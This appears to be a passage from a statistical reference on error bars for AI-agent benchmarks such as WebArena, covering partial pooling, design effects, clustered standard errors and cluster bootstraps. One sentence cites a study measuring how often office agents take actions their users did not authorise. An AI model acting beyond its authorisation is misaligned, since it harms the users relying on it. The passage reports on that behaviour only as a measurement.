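Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested partial pooling on language models' accuracy by topic. They repeatedly drew small samples from large sets of questions, estimated each model's accuracy on each topic, and compared the estimates with its accuracy on all the available questions. Their formula combines two figures for each topic:

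> estimate = [σ² ÷ (σ² + A)] × predicted accuracy + [A ÷ (σ² + A)] × observed accuracy

The predicted accuracy comes from a regression model trained on all the topics, using information such as the questions' text and how confident the evaluated model was in its answers. σ² is the uncertainty in the observed accuracy, and A, also estimated from all the topics, is how much the topics' true accuracies vary around the predictions. If the predictions are good, A is small and the estimate relies on them more.

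On multiple-choice tests, pooling reduced the average squared error by 30% compared with the raw accuracies. In a separate test with exactly ten questions per topic, the median reduction was 19%, and with 50 questions it was 14%. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, however, the raw accuracies had a lower average error than the pooled estimates.

The formula needs care with very small templates. The paper's simple estimate of σ² for accuracy is r × (1 − r) ÷ n, where r is the observed accuracy. If an agent succeeds on 0 of 3 instances, this variance is zero, as it is with the normal approximation, so the formula would leave the accuracy estimate at 0%. The beta-binomial model avoids this problem.

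Medical statisticians use similar methods to estimate how well a treatment works in different groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate estimates for each group. A tester could likewise check whether raw or pooled rates better predict web agents' results on new instances.

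### When pooling hides a real failure

The main objection to partial pooling is that readers who see only the pooled estimate may mistake a complete failure for occasional success. For example, the terminal agent scored 0 of 10 on ServiceNow's impersonation tasks, but with the prior fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 above, its pooled estimate is about 14%. With only three instances, all failed, the estimate would be about 34%.

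Publishing the raw count next to the pooled estimate largely solves this. For example, "0 of 3, pooled estimate 34%" shows that the agent never succeeded on this template and that the estimate comes mostly from other templates.

Group-level predictors can also make the estimate more realistic by pooling each template towards similar templates instead of the overall average. Suppose an agent passes 70% of all instances but only 40% of those on GitLab, and a + b is 4. If the agent passes on 0 of 3 instances of a GitLab template, the template's estimate is 40% when pooled towards the overall average, but 23% when pooled towards the GitLab average.

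Predictors help only if they are related to what is difficult for the agent. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiments, removing information about the questions' text and topic had little effect on the regression model's accuracy. A predictor for the site wouldn't have helped with impersonation, because the terminal agent did well on most other ServiceNow tasks.

Pooling is also designed to minimize the average error over all templates, so it can make the estimate for one unusual template worse. Likewise, the confidence intervals that Fogliato and colleagues use are designed to contain the true accuracy for 95% of groups on average, so the probability for a particular group can be below 95%. If a company plans to automate one particular task, a pooled estimate is a poor substitute for testing more instances of that task.

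## How do shared templates affect the error bar on the overall score?

Shared templates usually make the error bar on an overall score wider than it would be for the same number of independent tasks. WebArena's 812 instances come from 241 templates, and an agent that passes one instance of a template is more likely to pass the others. Another instance of the same template therefore adds less information than a task from a new template.

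The error bar on a score is usually a 95% margin, or 1.96 standard errors on either side. If the 812 instances were unrelated, an agent scoring 50% would have a margin of about 3.4 percentage points. If the agent always passed either all or none of a template's instances, the benchmark would contain only 241 independent results, and the margin would be about 6.3 points. The margin for real agents falls between these two values.

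### A quick approximation

Survey statisticians have long had the same problem when they interview several people from one village or school. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* explains, Leslie Kish's 1965 formula gives the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance, called the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

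Here m is the number of instances per template, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a template are. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

WebArena has 3.37 instances per template on average. Assuming a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2.37 × 0.5, or 2.18. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, 1.48, so at a 50% score it rises from 3.4 to 5.1 points. The effective sample size is 812 / 2.18, or about 372, which means that WebArena's 812 tasks give the same precision as about 372 unrelated tasks.

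| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 812 | 3.4 points |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 656 | 3.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 475 | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 372 | 5.1 points |
| 0.7 | 2.66 | 305 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 3.37 | 241 | 6.3 points |

The average number of instances per template works reasonably well for m if the templates are of similar size. If they aren't, a better value is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of instances. For five templates with one instance each and five with five each, the average is 3 but the better value is 4.3.

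Even a weak correlation widens the error bar substantially when each template has many tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts come from templates. With a ρ of 0.1 and 25 prompts per template, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

Adding instances to existing templates narrows the error bar on the overall score much less than the one on a single template's pass rate, because the formula caps the effective sample size at the number of templates divided by ρ. With a ρ of 0.5, adding the 1,598 instances needed to give every WebArena template ten would reduce the margin only from 5.1 to 4.7 points. Adding 1,598 tasks that each have a new template would reduce it to about 2.4 points, but would take far more work.

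### Miller's clustered standard error

A tester who has the result of every instance doesn't need to assume a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a formula from the social sciences to AI evaluation that uses the results directly. For passes and failures, it is:

> clustered SE = √{SE² + [sum over templates, and over pairs i ≠ j within each, of (x_i − p) × (x_j − p)] ÷ N²}

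- **SE** is the ordinary standard error, √[p × (1 − p) ÷ N], which treats all instances as unrelated.
- **N** is the total number of instances.
- **x_i** and **x_j** are the results of two instances of the same template, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
- **p** is the overall success rate.

The product of two instances' deviations from the mean score is positive if the agent passed both or failed both, and negative if it passed only one. For an agent that scores 80%, two failures in one template add 0.64, two passes add 0.04, and a split result subtracts 0.16. Clusters of failures therefore widen a strong agent's error bar the most. If the products sum to zero, the clustered standard error equals the ordinary one.

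The formula simplifies to one that is easier to calculate. If the agent passes s of a template's n instances:

> clustered SE = √[sum over templates of (s − n × p)²] ÷ N

Accounting for shared templates can double the standard error, as it does for one of the two invented agents from the start of this reference. Each agent passes 20 of 40 instances, from ten templates with four instances each, so both have an ordinary standard error of 7.9 points. Agent B passes all four instances of five templates and none of the others. Each template's pass count is therefore two above or below the two expected at a 50% pass rate, and the clustered standard error is √(10 × 2²) ÷ 40, or 15.8 points.

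Agent A passes exactly two instances of every template, so its clustered standard error is zero. Such an even result would be very unlikely by chance, and ten templates are too few to take the zero literally. Still, the example shows that clustering doesn't always widen an error bar. If every template contains the same mix of easy and hard instances, the ordinary formula can overstate the uncertainty.

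### How large is the difference in practice?

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The last column gives ρ, estimated using the approximation above.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied ρ |
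|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The ratio of 3.05 on DROP comes partly from its large groups, with about 16 questions per passage. RACE-H has about 3.3 questions per passage, almost the same as WebArena's 3.4 instances per template. But RACE-H's ratio isn't a good guide to WebArena, because two instances of a template usually need the same steps, while two questions about one passage can test quite different things.

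Researchers don't appear to have published this ratio for a web-agent benchmark, but some results allow a rough estimate. For the ServiceNow study by Bechard and colleagues, we can fit the beta-binomial model from the previous section to each web agent's chances of passing one instance and three instances of a template. The fitted ρ ranges from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6. With ten instances per template, clustered standard errors would be about 1.5 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones. If the same correlations held on WebArena, the ratio would be 1.2 to 1.4, and the margin at a 50% score would be 4.0 to 4.8 points.

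Tests of other kinds of agent also suggest that the correlation is substantial. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a network configuration benchmark, the template and its narrow category together explained a median of 37.5% of the variation in scores.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often office agents take actions the user didn't authorise, on 201 tasks from 47 templates. Its error bars allow for shared templates. For two differences between models, the margins of error are about 8.0 and 9.3 points. The ordinary formula for two separate scores gives about 6.9 and 6.8, so the paper's margins are 15% and 36% wider, even though comparing models on the same tasks usually narrows them.

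### Resampling whole templates

Another way to calculate the error bar is the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 241 templates at random from the benchmark's 241, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the results of each drawn template together, including any repeated runs.
3. Calculate the overall score from the drawn templates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

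An ordinary bootstrap draws instances individually instead of keeping each template's instances together, which makes the interval too narrow. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, because the standard error formula gives nearly the same answer. Bootstrapping is more useful for complicated measures that have no such formula, such as across-instance pass^k.

Both methods need a reasonable number of templates. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tests whether profession-specific instructions help models with scientific tasks, calls the cluster bootstrap unstable with fewer than eight groups. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses the bootstrap with 15 tasks, each attempted five times. The resulting intervals are about 1.5 times as wide as those that treat every attempt as independent, but the study calls them approximate. For its regression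 results, it replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.14.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one template. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) points out that some of WebArena's 241 templates are paraphrases, such as one for the minimum travel time by car between two places and another for the estimated driving time between two cities. Merging templates with similar wording left 136 groups, or about six instances each. With a ρ of 0.5, the margin at a 50% score would then be 6.4 points instead of 5.1. But the correlation would probably be lower in these broader groups, and with a ρ of 0.3 the margin would be 5.4 points.

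### The error bar on a macro average

A macro average has a simpler standard error, because each template contributes just one number, its pass rate. The tester only needs the standard deviation of those numbers:

> SE of macro average = standard deviation of the templates' pass rates ÷ √T

The standard error is the standard deviation of the template pass rates divided by the square root of the number of templates. This calculation already accounts for similar results among tasks from the same template. In the earlier example with pass rates of 90%, 0% and 50%, the standard deviation is 45.1 points and the standard error is 26.0 points. Three templates are far too few for a useful estimate of performance on other templates.

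Some researchers instead calculate the uncertainty within each group and combine the results. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for 16 types of industrial equipment, does this for its macro averages. The method treats the 16 types as fixed and measures only how much the score would vary with different questions about them. In the three-template example, it gives a standard error of about 12 points, less than half of 26.0.

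An error bar applies only to the kind of average it was computed for. In *WebGrader* (2026), Chen, Liu and Zhang compare two ways of training a model to build websites. Their method leads by 7.9 points when each of the 647 checks counts equally, and by 5.7 points when each of the 101 requested websites counts equally. The published interval of 1.9 to 9.5 points is for the 5.7-point lead.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

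If two agents attempt the same instances, the tester should calculate the error bar from the differences between their results. Miller's paired clustered formula does this while allowing for shared templates:

> paired clustered SE = √[sum over templates of (D − n × d)²] ÷ N

D is the number of instances of the template that only agent A passed, minus the number that only agent B passed. The average difference per instance over the whole benchmark is d, and n is again the number of instances in the template.

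Suppose a benchmark has 30 templates with three instances each:

| Templates | Result on each template | D |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A passes all three, B fails all three | 3 |
| 2 | B passes all three, A fails all three | −3 |
| 22 | Both agents get the same results | 0 |

Agent A wins on 18 instances and agent B on 6, so A leads by 12 ÷ 90, or 13.3 points. We would expect each template to contribute 3 × 0.133, or 0.4, to the lead. The standard error is then:

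> √[6 × (3 − 0.4)² + 2 × (−3 − 0.4)² + 22 × (0 − 0.4)²] ÷ 90 = √67.2 ÷ 90 = 9.1 points

The 95% interval runs from −4.5 to 31.2 points, so the lead could be due to the choice of templates. The ordinary paired formula gives a standard error of 5.3 points and an interval from 3.0 to 23.7, which would make agent A look clearly better. That formula treats the 18 wins and 6 losses as independent, although the wins come from only six templates and the losses from two.

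A tester can also use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two agents' results, keeping each template's results together, and counts how often the lead is at least as large as the one observed. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, applies a similar test to 60 groups of three paired attempts. One system won 21 of the attempts and lost 15, and the p-value was 0.52. McNemar's exact test, which treats the attempts as unrelated, would give 0.41.

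Clustering often matters less for the difference between two agents' scores than for a single score, because pairing largely cancels the effect of templates that are hard for both agents. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' stored notes, found a design effect of 3.75 for individual scores. For paired differences, the clustered standard errors were 0.93 to 1.15 times the ordinary ones. Its clusters were random seeds, though, and the gap between two web agents with different strengths may vary much more across templates.

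Some leads are too small to be convincing even without clustering. NorthCUA-Pro leads GPT-6 Astra on WebArena-Verified by 19 instances, or 2.3 points. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that the correlation between two leading models' scores on the same questions is usually between 0.3 and 0.7. Even at 0.7, the margin of error on this lead without clustering would be about 2.4 points.

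### Are the templates a sample?

Researchers disagree about whether the error bar should include variation between templates. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The score is then an estimate of an underlying skill, and a different sample would have given a different score. If whole templates are the units sampled, the error bar has to account for clustering by template.

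Others may care only about the tasks in the benchmark. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where a learner only needs to know those answers. Variation between questions is then not a source of error, and the only uncertainty comes from the agent giving different results on different runs. Wang thinks that most evaluations are meant to measure a general ability, so this variation usually can't be ignored. (For simplicity, that paper leaves out the clustered correction.)

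One can also take an intermediate view and treat the templates as fixed but their instances as a sample. The resulting error bar would suit a company that needs an agent for only 33 kinds of office task, but with new names and dates every week.

Treating the templates as a sample from a wider set, rather than as fixed, can make the error bar several times larger. For GPT-4o's 330 runs on WorkArena in 2024, Drouin and colleagues reported a success rate of 42.7%, with a standard error of 1.5 points from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples results within fixed groups. The ordinary formula, which assumes independent runs, gives 2.7 points. If the groups were the 33 templates, the gap between 1.5 and 2.7 implies a within-template correlation (ρ) of about 0.7 and a clustered standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4o's average was therefore fairly precise for these 33 templates but a poor guide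 to its performance on other kinds of office task.

The main objection to treating the templates as a sample is that nobody drew them at random. Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's templates for a handful of sites they had chosen. A clustered standard error doesn't correct for templates that are unlike what users ask for. It also doesn't cover the uncertainty about new websites, because all the templates on one site share its menus and layout. Accounting for that would require clustering by site, and WebArena has too few sites to estimate the standard error reliably.

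This is a good reason not to read too much into a clustered error bar, but it doesn't justify a narrower one. If a paper claims that one agent is better at using websites in general, having only 241 templates makes that claim less certain, and the choice of sites adds more uncertainty.

The right error bar therefore depends on what a paper claims:

| Claim | What could have been different | Error bar |
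|---|---|---|
| The agent passed 600 of these 812 instances in this test | Nothing | None |
| It would score about the same if it repeated the 812 instances | The runs | Variation between repeated runs |
| It would score about the same on new instances of these templates | The instances and runs | Resample instances within each template |
| It would score about the same on other tasks of this general kind | The templates, instances and runs | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap |
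| It is a better web agent than another one | The templates, instances and runs | Paired clustered standard error |

Web-agent papers often make the last kind of claim without the matching error bar. As *FlyAOC* (2026) notes, the original WebArena and OSWorld papers give scores without formal confidence intervals. *Go-Browse* (2025) uses a paired bootstrap on WebArena and reports moderate confidence that its agent improves on GPT-4o mini (p = 0.108) and another small agent (p = 0.094). The bootstrap treats the tasks as a sample, but the description of the test doesn't mention shared templates, so the evidence may be weaker than these p-values suggest. *MAG* also resamples individual tasks for its confidence intervals, despite its warning about new templates.

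Some recent studies state which kind of uncertainty they measure. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which tests when agents should stop and hand over a task, calculates standard errors by repeatedly splitting a fixed pool of task families in different ways. It explains that these errors don't measure uncertainty about new families, and also reports intervals from resampling whole families. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, reports one interval that resamples its 26 tasks and another that holds them fixed. The fixed-task interval, 0.305 to 0.326, covers only the uncertainty in the average score on those 26 tasks that comes from chance variation among three runs.
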